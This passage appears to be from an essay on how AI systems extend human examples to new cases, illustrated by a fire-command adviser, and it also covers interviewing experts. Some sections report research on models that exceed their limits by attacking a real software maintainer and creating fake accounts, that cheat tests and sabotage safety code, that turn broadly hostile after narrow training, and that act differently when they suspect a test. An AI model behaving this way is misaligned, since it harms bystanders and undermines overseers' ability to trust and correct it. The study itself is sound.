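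However, Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may describe an intent too broadly or too narrowly, and that their system doesn't measure its confidence or withhold answers when confidence is low. They used GPT-4o, so a current model might describe intents more accurately. But that won't help if the demonstrators had no settled intent about the new case. The system must either match each new object to something in the demonstrations or treat it as irrelevant. If the burning tower contained a computer running an uploaded mind, the system would have to count the computer as a resident or as equipment, and the commanders have never made a choice that favours either answer.

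## How trained models extend human examples to new cases

Amin and colleagues describe a demonstration that a robot could easily misread. A person moves a cup of coffee around a table and keeps it away from a laptop. The robot may learn to avoid laptops, although the person wanted it to keep liquids away from anything that water could damage. Both rules fit the demonstration, but only the second would protect a camera from a glass of juice.

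A language model can suggest the second rule because its training text contains many descriptions of people, drinks and electronics. Most chatbots and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, usually on a computer) get this kind of knowledge from pretraining, in which developers train a model to predict enormous amounts of human text. Developers then use demonstrations or feedback to shape the model's behaviour. If the examples leave something open, the model relies on what it learned in pretraining.

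Even if premise 4 is true, this makes it less important. Some of the model's additions will be about how the world works, such as how soon hot steel gives way, and others will be about what people want, such as how much danger a crew should accept. A model could correctly predict when the steel will give way and still misjudge how much danger the crew should accept.

### Outperforming the demonstrators

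An imitator can sometimes do better than everyone it learned from, even without outside knowledge. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to predict the next move in records of online chess games, without giving them the rules or a picture of the board. One model learned only from players rated up to 1,000, and another only from players rated up to 1,300. Both reached a rating of about 1,500.

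The improvement came from how the models chose their moves. A model that makes each move as often as its teachers did plays like an average of them. Zhang and colleagues proved that, if all the teachers face the same positions, this average can't beat the best teacher. They therefore lowered the temperature, a setting that makes a model favour its most probable choices. If p is the original probability of a choice and τ is the temperature, the new probability is

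p^(1/τ) ÷ (sum of p^(1/τ) over all the choices)

Suppose that each commander in a city has a 40 per cent chance of giving the best order at a house fire, and a 10 per cent chance of making each of six different mistakes. At a temperature of 1, a model trained to imitate them also gives the best order 40 per cent of the time. At 0.5 the figure rises to 73 per cent, and at 0.25 to 98 per cent. Lowering the temperature is in effect a vote among the commanders, which the best order wins because the mistakes are split six ways.

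A low temperature does harm when the most common choice is a mistake. Suppose 90 per cent of commanders would mistakenly send a crew into the tower, and 10 per cent would hold back because something looked wrong. At a temperature of 0.5, the imitator would hold back only about 1 per cent of the time.

Another model in the chess experiment learned from players rated up to 1,500 and did not surpass them. Its training games were less varied, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak player resembles a 1,500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of a 1,500-rated player and a stronger one. When a model does surpass the players it learned from, they describe this as the removal of errors and say it provides no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

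They also proved that a model can combine teachers with different specialities if each teacher guesses at random outside their own. A system might then learn about warehouses from one commander and houses from another. But commanders in an unfamiliar building don't guess at random, and they tend to make the same mistakes.

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model could also combine facts that different teachers know to answer a question that none of them could. Current models have gone well beyond this kind of imitation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's model has helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, whose solutions nobody could have demonstrated. Mathematics suits this because a system can try an argument, check it and try again.

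### Learning the rules of a new game

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of puzzle games that tests whether an AI can cope with an unfamiliar task (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the aim, so the player has to work out what each action does and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. The designers tried to make each game different from existing video games and from the others in the collection.

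In March 2026, people could solve all the games in ARC-AGI-3, while the best AI systems scored below 1 per cent. The ARC Prize foundation wrote at the time that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation were still well out of reach. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that, about six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the standard setup, in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9 per cent on a setup that is adapted to OpenAI's models and preserves their hidden reasoning between requests.

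ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 Astra as reaching 100 per cent in November. Zvi Mowshowitz's "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026) quotes ARC Prize as saying that this run used the adapted setup and that the model scored 70.3 per cent on the standard one.

These scores depend on how few actions a player needs, so a system can't do well by trying everything. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, and on the adapted setup GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept short notes on where the objects were, how they affected one another and its next steps.

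A system doesn't need one of the largest models to learn in this way. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that uses an openly available language model and scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard. Its agents test an idea about a game's rules by making a few moves, then record which rules they have confirmed and which they have ruled out. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, so the agents had to learn each game's rules while playing it.

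Premise 4 does not limit such a system much, because the system gets new information from the situation. An adviser with this ability might hear about two jammed doors, ask someone to measure the steel's temperature, and abandon the idea that this was a small fire in a sound building. Armstrong's claim that current models lack strong generalisation is hard to defend for tasks like this.

But the games can't show whether human values carried over to a new situation, because the designers deliberately left out culture, including words and conventions such as green meaning "go". Each game also has a fixed winning condition, so a player who misunderstands the aim finds out by failing to finish the level, whereas a commander who gives too little weight to the crew's lives gets no such signal.

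Experiments in games are also low-risk, since players can often undo a move and losing a level hurts nobody. In a tower, sending a crew across a floor would be an efficient way to find out whether it holds, but it could kill them. To reject that experiment, the adviser needs to care about the crew as well as understand the floor. If it doesn't care, greater skill at learning and planning may only make it more dangerous.

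### Broad lessons from narrow examples

A model's additions don't always stay close to the examples its developers gave it. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) reported a striking case in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o, a chatbot model that normally behaved well, on 6,000 further examples. In each one, a user asks for help with a program, and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw.

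The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were harmful or hostile, while the original model gave no such answers. Some stated that AI should enslave humanity, although the training set contained nothing about humanity. The trained model's rate of harmful or hostile answers was lower on a wider range of questions.

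In a control experiment especially relevant to demonstrations, the assistant supplied the same insecure code, but this time the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class on computer security. Supplying the code therefore helped the user instead of betraying them, and the model trained on these examples did not become hostile.

A plausible explanation is that the model learned what kind of assistant would give those answers, and then behaved like that assistant elsewhere. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) examines why the model didn't learn the narrower lesson. The researchers trained models on bad medical advice, and had to add a penalty for changing behaviour on other subjects to get a model that gave bad advice only about medicine. The broad change was more stable, and it was easier to learn since a smaller adjustment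 to the model fitted the examples equally well.

Harmless examples can also have odd effects. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained a model to give old-fashioned names for birds. It then answered some unrelated questions as though it were living in the nineteenth century, and mentioned the telegraph as a recent invention. The training examples were consistent with either using old names in the present or behaving as if it were in the past, and the model sometimes did the latter.

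Reward inference has the same problem, because several pairs of weights on smoke and structural weakness fit what the demonstrators did in every house fire. A pretrained model's knowledge of people makes some explanations of the demonstrations much easier to learn than others. This is usually an advantage, but the easiest explanation may not be the one the designers intended.

Suppose a model learns from 500 orders to send crews into burning houses, with no information about why the commanders gave them. Such orders could come from a careful commander who accepts some risk to save residents, or from one who cares about results and regards crews as expendable. If the model took on the second commander's character, it might also give callous advice about evacuation routes, staffing or injured firefighters, which the designers would never have thought to check.

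Broad generalisation can also help repair the damage. OpenAI researchers found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training on a few hundred good examples was enough to restore normal behaviour. They could also detect the misalignment inside the model as stronger activity of a pattern they associated with a toxic character. A designer may therefore be able to correct an unwanted lesson without an example for every subject it affected, but must find the lesson first.

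### Training on reasons

If a model infers a character from its examples, telling it the reason for an action should change what it learns. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this idea in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making the tests falsely report success. They then trained it on tasks that it could pass by using these tricks.

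Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. In another version of the training, the researchers told the model that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. It still cheated almost constantly, but its misbehaviour elsewhere was 75 to 90 per cent lower.

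This is further evidence that models do not learn from behaviour alone. However, designers training a fire adviser would prefer to start with good orders. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) offers a more direct comparison. It tested whether training could stop a model from taking harmful actions that would help it achieve its goal. Training on examples of an AI declining such actions reduced the rate of bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent, even though the examples closely resembled the test. When the researchers rewrote the same responses to include the AI's reflections on its values, the rate fell to 3 per cent.

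Anthropic also tried examples in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. These examples looked much less like the test, because the AI faced no temptation of its own, but they worked about as well. This result is useful because nobody can write an example for every future emergency. However, the test used scenarios that researchers had invented, in which the correct behaviour was fairly clear, so it provides less evidence about situations in which thoughtful people disagree.

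Reasons can help even in areas that have nothing to do with values. *LeAct* (2026) describes a method for learning from experts who recorded their actions but not their reasoning. The system works out a line of reasoning that could have led to each action, and a model learns to produce both the reasoning and the action. The paper tests this on simplified poker, a dice game and stacking cubes. Learning the reasoning helped the model follow the expert more closely when it couldn't memorise the right actions, but made little difference when it could.

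Reasoning that a system invents to explain an expert's choices is riskier when those choices are moral. In poker, invented reasoning is useful if it leads to the expert's move, even if the expert was thinking something else. But a system that invented the wrong reason for a commander's decision to send firefighters into a burning house would apply that same reason when deciding whether to send them into a burning tower. Designers would do better to use the commander's own reasons, if they can get them reliably.

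### Predicting what people would say

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability to Accurately Analyze Foundation Models Under Distribution Shift*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) measured how well a reward model predicts people's preferences when the material is unfamiliar. The model became less accurate when either the questions or the answers differed from those in its training data. Unfamiliar answers lowered its accuracy more than unfamiliar questions did.

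The reward model is less reliable when the system's ideas are unlike anything people have rated, which is a problem for designers who want the system to find new solutions. A plan to cool the tower's steel from outside might get a poor score because it is bad, or because the reward model wasn't trained on anything like it. The same gap in training could also give a dangerous plan a good score.

Later reward models scored higher on the older tests, so Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder one, *RewardBench 2*, using questions that earlier benchmarks had not included. Reward models scored about 20 percentage points lower on it than on its predecessor. Part of this drop comes from the change in format. On the older test, a model picked the better of two answers, while on most of the new one it picks the best of four. If a model is right about any pair 90 per cent of the time, and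 its errors are independent, it will rank the best answer above all three others only about 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). The drop is therefore a poor measure of how much unfamiliar questions reduce accuracy.

Language models can also predict moral judgments directly. In *Can AI Language Models Replace Human Participants?* (2023), Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios with average human ratings and found a correlation of 0.95. This is weak evidence about new cases because the scenarios came from published research, and some may have been in the model's training data.

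A high correlation can also hide important disagreements. Suppose people rate the acceptability of three plans at 2, 3 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, and a model rates them at 1, 3 and 5. The correlation is perfect, but an adviser that may carry out any plan the model rates above 4.5 could carry out the third, which people rated only 4. A later paper, *ChatGPT Does Not Replicate Human Moral Judgments* (2025), found that ChatGPT's ratings correlated strongly with people's but tended to be more extreme.

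Binz and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence on new cases in *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition*. They trained a language model on more than 10 million choices from about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted behaviour in experiments outside this collection, including one on moral decisions about whom a self-driving car should save. The original language model may have absorbed text about that famous experiment, but Centaur had not trained on the participants' choices.

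Pretrained models can often extend people's judgments to cases that were not in the examples. This improves on a system that has only records of orders. However, Centaur is designed to predict what people choose, including their mistakes.

Researchers can check a model's predictions of human judgments by asking people, whether the case involves self-driving cars or an uploaded mind in a burning computer. But people's answers about the uploaded mind may be first reactions that would change after an hour's discussion. A model might then predict the survey correctly and still be a poor guide to what those people would want after thinking it over.

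### Knowing the answer and acting on it

Even a model that can predict what people would say may not act accordingly. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise against a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet and went beyond the exercise. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that the attack caused no harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs.

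During the attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a character in the exercise. If it failed to recognise the situation because it lacked the relevant facts, better information should have prevented the failure. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by replaying the episode in a simulation, starting just before the model submitted the code.

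In long tasks, models rely on a summary of their earlier work. The researchers inserted up to 16 pieces of information into this summary, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the attack was within the scope of the task.

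After about four additions, the model described an attack as harmful and out of scope more often than not. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section to the summary with an instruction not to attack, which reduced the attacks to 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would harm real people. The result depended partly on what the researchers asked. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

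The gap may exist partly because a direct question draws the model's attention to something it would otherwise have overlooked. Depending on the model, 11 to 57 per cent of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people. The models resemble the Boeing 747 pilots who knew the right responses to an emergency but struggled to recognise when they applied. When asked about harm, a model has less to recognise on its own. Overlooking harm can't fully explain the gap, because a few attacks continued after an explicit instruction to stop.

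Järviniemi and colleagues also found signs of what they call motivated reasoning. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the software project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the model to continue. Mythos 5 used such arguments more than the other models, including less capable ones from Anthropic, so a lack of general ability is unlikely to be the cause.

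Anthropic describes a similar incident, in which Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to a public software library. It repeatedly said that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet.

The researchers suspect that training had rewarded the model for completing tasks, but they had little information about that training and call their evidence indirect. The earlier experiment on cheating gives some support to a related explanation, that training a model to give good answers may not change how it acts. After the model in that experiment had learned to cheat, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave it safety training based on ordinary conversations. It then behaved well in conversations but continued to misbehave in tasks where it acted as an agent.

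A fire adviser could fail in the same way. It might learn from thousands of interviews how commanders weigh a firefighter's life against a resident's, and reproduce their answers perfectly. But if its designers then trained it in simulated fires that rewarded only the number of rescues, it might send a crew to a probable death and justify the order by reasoning that the floor would hold. Questioning the adviser about its values would not reveal the problem. The designers would need to compare its orders during long simulated fires with its answers about the same fires.

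Such tests have limits too. AISI also put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60 per cent of runs, while Anthropic's later models did so in 1 per cent or fewer. But the later models were much more likely to suspect they were being tested, so Järviniemi and colleagues couldn't tell whether these models had become safer or just better at recognising a test.

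Two tests can rank the same models in opposite order. OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without the safeguards it has in normal use, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In AISI's exercises, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to deliver malicious code in 7 per cent of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent.

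The tests measured somewhat different things. AISI's finding for GPT-6 Astra is also hard to interpret, because the model stated in 89 per cent of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it may behave differently when it believes they are real. Still, a designer who saw only OpenAI's test would have expected a large improvement everywhere. A good record in one set of new situations, like a commander's record in house fires, is mainly evidence about similar situations.

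The gap between answers and actions also suggests a precaution. If a model often recognises harm when asked about it, designers can have each dangerous order judged by a separate copy, one that has not worked on the task, before anyone carries it out. This copy should not rely on the adviser's explanation. In the software library incident, Anthropic's monitoring system would probably have missed the attack because the model's reasoning made its actions seem acceptable. At the tower, the copy would need to see the temperature readings and the reports of jammed doors directly.

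## Asking people about situations they have not experienced

Before commanders use an adviser at a fire in a tower with bare steel, its designers need to find out what people would want it to do there. The commanders have never fought such a fire, so the designers have to ask about an imagined one. Another difficulty is that experts often can't explain how they do things they have done hundreds of times.

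### What experts leave out

Kahneman and Klein describe neonatal nurses who detected infections before blood tests did but could not at first explain how. Researchers learned more by asking about particular babies, using cognitive task analysis, a family of interview methods for finding the cues and reasoning behind skilled work. Later research confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and led to a training programme for new nurses.

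In *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, Militello (1995) used similar interviews to study how nurses recognise a bowel disease that kills 20 to 40 per cent of the babies who develop it. She asked 19 nurses from three hospitals to recall a baby in whom they had correctly suspected the disease, one in whom they had wrongly suspected it, and one whose early signs they had missed.

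Nursing textbooks often listed the signs of the disease without separating early ones from late ones. Militello could use the nurses' accounts to sort them into early signs in the gut, such as a swelling belly, general signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity, and late signs, such as a hard or discoloured belly. The early signs are hard to interpret because most babies in intensive care show them at some point. A nurse who saw one or two would start watching for others. If two or more occurred together with signs of infection, the nurse would usually call a doctor. Any late sign meant the baby needed immediate attention.

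A system that learned only from the nurses' calls to doctors would miss the first stage, when a nurse has noticed something and is waiting to see what follows. But Militello did not measure how well each sign predicted the disease, and she found few differences between highly experienced nurses and those with one to three years in intensive care. The interviews therefore show what nurses look for, but not which signs make a nurse accurate.

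Surgeons leave out a great deal even when they are trying to teach. Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues (2008), in *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills*, filmed three surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera. All three were known as outstanding teachers, and the researchers asked them to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. The researchers then interviewed them and listed 26 essential steps, along with the main decisions, such as how hard a doctor can push without causing harm. While teaching, the three surgeons had explained how to perform 50, 30 and 26 per cent of the steps, and described 43, 25 and 38 per cent of the decisions.

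Sullivan and colleagues think that years of practice had made much of the procedure automatic, so the surgeons no longer had conscious access to it. The researchers' list came from interviews with the same three surgeons, so it can't include anything the surgeons didn't mention either time.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) describes a later experiment in which three further surgeons helped establish the full list of steps for a cricothyrotomy, an emergency opening in the neck that lets a patient breathe. The experts who taught the procedure left out, on average, 51 per cent of the actions and 73 per cent of the decisions. In interviews afterwards, they described 44 per cent of all the steps without prompting and 66 per cent with prompting.

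Even skilled questioning therefore missed about a third of the steps. If each expert forgot a random third, independently of the others, three experts together would miss only about 4 per cent (0.34³). But if practice has made the same steps automatic for all of them, a second and third interview will add much less.

Experts may also omit more when they describe a procedure without help. Clark, Pugh and colleagues (2012), in *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, asked trauma surgeons how to insert a shunt, a temporary tube that carries blood past a damaged artery. Surgeons who described it unaided left out nearly 70 per cent of the necessary decisions. One surgeon, chosen at random for a cognitive task analysis interview, gave a more complete and accurate description than the unaided surgeons. One interview is weak evidence of how well the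 method works, but the result agrees with the other two experiments.

A recording of a procedure can miss what prompted a person's actions. A film of a colonoscopy, for example, shows that the surgeon stopped pushing, but not what the surgeon felt just before. Training a model on people's reasons can change its behaviour more than training it on their actions alone, but designers can only use the reasons that people can put into words.

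### Taking an expert back through a difficult case

The critical decision method is a form of cognitive task analysis that grew out of the research on fire commanders. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) describes how an interviewer takes an expert through one real incident several times, in more detail each time, instead of asking how the expert usually works. No commander can describe the skyscraper fire this way, but an interviewer can start with a real fire that shares some of its causes.

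The interviewer first looks for a case where a less experienced person might have failed, or where the expert made a mistake. Klein and MacGregor prefer incidents from the previous three months, though they found that people seem to remember dramatic ones well even after a year or more. Suppose a commander pulled a crew out of a steel-framed warehouse a few minutes before its roof fell in. That fire would be more useful to ask about than a typical house fire, because the commander had to judge how the heated steel would behave.

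Interviewers can save an expert's time by learning the basics first. In *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis*, Hoffman (2005) recalls a project on interpreting aerial photographs in which the researchers studied the basic terms before interviewing anyone, since it would have made no sense to ask an expert what limestone is. Similarly, an interviewer at the fire service should already know how heat shielding works.

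As in the interviews with the 26 fire officers, the commander then tells the whole story, and the interviewer builds a timeline from it. The commander often also draws a map. At the warehouse, the crew might have gone in at 9.10, reported a jammed door at 9.18 and received the order to leave at 9.21. The timeline shows where to ask more questions, here about the three minutes between the report and the order.

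The interviewer also asks about each point at which the commander's understanding changed, including what the commander noticed, what they expected to happen next, what they were trying to achieve, and what they wanted to know but could not find out. Klein and MacGregor distinguish between news that makes a goal more specific and news that replaces it. The news that the door was jammed replaced the goal of putting out the fire with the goal of getting the crew out.

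The interviewer also asks whether the fire reminded the commander of an earlier one. In one of the original interviews, a commander had moved a crowd back after remembering a billboard that crashed into the street when fire burned away its supports. The two fires may have looked different, but the commander recognized the same cause of danger in both. An adviser needs to make this kind of connection when a building looks unlike any in its records.

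Finally, the interviewer asks "what if" questions. When researchers asked wildfire crew commanders what would have happened if they had not taken some action, the answers revealed what the commanders had expected and why they had acted. A designer could go further and change one fact about the warehouse at a time until it resembled the tower. For example, the interviewer could ask, "What if the steel had lost its heat shielding?", then "What if there had been hardly any smoke?", and then "What if two hundred people had been trapped above the fire?"

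Changing one fact at a time can separate features that always occurred together in the records, such as smoke and structural weakness. It can also reveal priorities. In the earlier case of the crew of six who might save 20 people, the interviewer can gradually raise the probability of collapse, p, until the commander would no longer send the crew in. If the commander simply weighs expected deaths, this stopping point reveals w, the weight they give to a firefighter's life:

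w = 20 × (1 − p) / (6 × p)

A commander who would stop at 40 per cent has a w of 5, and one who would stop at 77 per cent has a w of about 1. The interviewer should still ask for their reasons, because a commander who would stop at 40 per cent might be thinking of the crew's consent instead of weighing deaths.

Sometimes a commander will have no idea what bare steel would change. That is a useful answer, and the interviewer should then ask who would know. Kahneman and Klein observe that structural engineers recognise when to consult a colleague who works with different models or materials, so an engineer might also refer the interviewer to someone else.

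The method works least well for decisions made by recognition, which are the ones designers most need it for. Klein and MacGregor found it particularly difficult to obtain the cues behind these decisions because commanders were less conscious of those cues. It was easier when the commanders had had time to deliberate. Kahneman and Klein warn that researchers can't expect people to explain their own decisions accurately, so designers should treat a commander's account as evidence about the decision rather than an accurate record of it.

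These interviews also take a lot of work. Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate that capturing one hour of focused expertise takes a trained analyst 30 to 35 hours. At that rate, capturing an hour from each of a hundred commanders would take at least 3,000 hours.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

The critical decision method depends on something having already gone wrong, or nearly gone wrong, for somebody. Klein designed the premortem to help teams find weaknesses in a plan nobody has tried yet.

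*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes the steps. Once everybody knows the plan, the leader announces that it has failed spectacularly. Team members spend a few minutes separately writing down every reason they can think of. They take turns reading out one reason each until the list is complete, and the project manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan. People find it easier to mention a doubt when everybody has to explain a failure than when they would be criticising a plan their colleagues like. In one session, a man who had been silent throughout a long meeting pointed out that the team's software would take hours to run on some laptops in the field. The developers already had a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it.

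The adviser's designers might bring together several commanders, a structural engineer and someone who maintains tall buildings. The leader says that the adviser sent a crew into a tower and that the floors collapsed ten minutes later. A commander might write that the crew's radios failed, and the engineer might write that an explosion had stripped the shielding from the steel. The maintenance worker might know that contractors sometimes remove shielding to reach pipes and don't replace it. For each reason, the designers can work out what the adviser would have needed to ask or measure before giving the order.

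They should then repeat the exercise with the opposite failure, because they will collect only reasons for caution if every case they imagine is a collapse. In this version, the adviser kept the crew out, the building did not collapse and two hundred people died.

The evidence for premortems is encouraging but limited. Klein reports that imagining an event has already happened improves people's ability to correctly identify reasons for it by 30 per cent. *The premortem*, a review of the research, points out that the 1989 experiment behind this figure counted the reasons people gave without assessing their quality. The review also describes a 2010 experiment in which 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its disadvantages did. Lower confidence is an improvement only if the students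 were too confident to begin with.

A 2016 experiment provides better evidence because it compared people's answers with a real case. Teams drawn from 101 experienced managers and engineers had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new type of fuse to a torpedo. Compared with teams that used ordinary brainstorming, teams that used a premortem found more risks that expert judges rated as both creative and plausible. They were also better at identifying the unexpected problems that had occurred in the real project the exercise was based on.

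*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) describes experiments with 2,345 people, who mostly predicted sports results or set themselves health goals. The premortem reduced overconfidence, but people who did one were more likely to blame failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, and no more likely to do anything to improve their results. These people were working alone on their own predictions and goals, so a team of engineers might respond differently. Still, an answer like "the wind changed" would not help the designers of a fire adviser much, so they could ask each person to add an early sign of the problem and something the adviser could do about it.

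A premortem also can't supply knowledge that none of its participants have. Before September 2001, a group of New York fire commanders and the engineers who had reassured them might have listed many ways to lose a crew in the World Trade Center without mentioning a rapid collapse. Designers therefore need participants who know different things.

### Whether to trust answers about imagined cases

Both methods can end with people saying what they would do in a situation they have only imagined. Psychologists have tested such answers by giving some people a hypothetical moral choice and others one they believed was real.

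FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, studied whether people would let someone else receive electric shocks in exchange for money. When the question was hypothetical, 64 per cent said they would never do this. When people believed the shocks and the money were real, 96 per cent let the other person receive at least some shocks.

In a second experiment, people who were given more details about the hypothetical situation gave answers closer to what others had actually done. People given a brief question may have had to fill in the details themselves and left out how tempting the money would be. This supports giving commanders a full description of the tower, with times, reports and the number of people trapped, instead of asking them how much risk is acceptable in general.

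In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) tested a version of the trolley problem with mice. Participants saw two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. They believed that the five mice would receive a painful shock unless they pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse received a shock. Of the people who faced this choice, 84 per cent pressed the button, compared with 66 per cent of people who only read about it and said they would. The participants' answers to standard trolley-style dilemmas did not predict who would press the button.

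This last result may partly reflect a difference between the problems, rather than a flaw in using questionnaires to learn people's values. The standard dilemmas are mostly about killing people, and someone who would never kill one person to save five might readily shock one mouse to spare five. The comparison between the 84 and 66 per cent does not have this weakness, because both groups faced the same choice.

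The two experiments don't suggest a simple correction for designers to apply to hypothetical answers. With money at stake, people behaved worse than the hypothetical answers suggested, at least by most people's standards. In the mouse experiment, people were more willing to cause a small harm to prevent a larger one than the hypothetical answers suggested. So a commander's answer about an imagined tower could be too cautious or too bold.

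It is also debatable whether an adviser should follow the real choice when it differs from the hypothetical one. Someone who says they would never hurt a stranger for money, and then does, may have given the better answer the first time. That answer failed to predict what the person did, but it may be a better guide to what they would want an AI to do, because temptation did not distort it. But a hypothetical answer can also be wrong because the person did not understand what was at stake. Designers can tell these cases apart more easily if they show people both choices and ask which one they stand by.

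The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some experiences, such as having a child, teach people something they could not have learned in any other way, and may also change what they care about. She concludes that people can't rationally choose such an experience by imagining how much they will value it. Asking those who have had it doesn't solve the problem, in her view, because a person can have good evidence about how most parents feel and still not know what being a parent would be like for them.

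The argument is weak when applied to most questions about the tower. A commander can judge that two hundred deaths are worse than six without knowing what it is like to be in a collapsing building. The argument matters more when the question is whether to save an uploaded mind, because the answer may depend partly on what being an upload is like, if it is like anything, and nobody can report that from experience.

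Paul's second point, that experience can change what people care about, matters for ordinary commanders too. Suppose a commander who has never lost a firefighter has a w of 1, and one who has lost three has a w of 5. The second may have learned how bad such a death is, or may be giving too much weight to a painful memory. An interviewer can't settle this by asking either of them what they would do. Recording each commander's history beside their answer would be more useful, because others could then see where the disagreement comes from.

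### Letting a machine choose the questions

A designer can't ask people about every possible fire, so the choice of imaginary cases matters. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) had a system learn a model of how its environment works, then use it to generate behaviour for a person to rate. The system looked for behaviour that its current reward model scored very high or very low, behaviour whose score was uncertain, and behaviour unlike any it had seen.

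If a person gives a low rating to something the reward model scored highly, they have found a mistake that the system might otherwise have exploited. Cases where the model is uncertain are informative because either rating would change it. In tests with simulated users on a navigation task and a car-racing game, this method learned rewards that transferred to new starting conditions better than those learned by earlier methods. It could also learn to recognise dangerous states before the system acted in the real environment. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz et al., 2022) used the approach with real people in a three-dimensional game and found about a tenth as much unsafe behaviour as with standard reinforcement learning.

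The imagined cases are only as good as the model that generates them. A system that has learned about fire only from house fires could generate thousands more, perhaps some very strange, without ever including a tower with bare steel. Its designers would have to add what engineers know about steel, or the results of a premortem.

A language model can draw on much wider knowledge and ask questions in words. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had a model interview people about what they wanted from a system, including their views on when it might be acceptable to steal. The model could ask open questions or make up borderline cases. The answers often helped it predict people's later judgments better than instructions they had written or examples they had labelled. People also said the interview took less effort and raised considerations they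 had not thought of.

This could make the critical decision method much cheaper. A model could carry out the first interview with each commander, and a human interviewer could follow up on the most puzzling answers. To avoid suggesting answers, the model should first ask what the commander noticed. If it asked whether the jammed door had made the commander worry about the steel, the commander might agree and later remember it that way.

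In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to collect the values behind people's choices. A chatbot asked each person what an AI should do in a difficult conversation, such as one with a user seeking advice about an abortion, and worked out with them what they thought the AI should pay attention to. Other participants then judged which of two such values was wiser for that situation. These judgments form the links between values in what the paper calls a moral graph.

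In a trial with 500 Americans, 89 per cent felt well represented by the process, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not voted the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about an abortion, often rose to the top without the researchers deciding in advance who was an expert. These results show that people can accept the method, but they may agree on a value and still be wrong about it. If a fire creates a situation that is new to everyone, nobody has the relevant experience.

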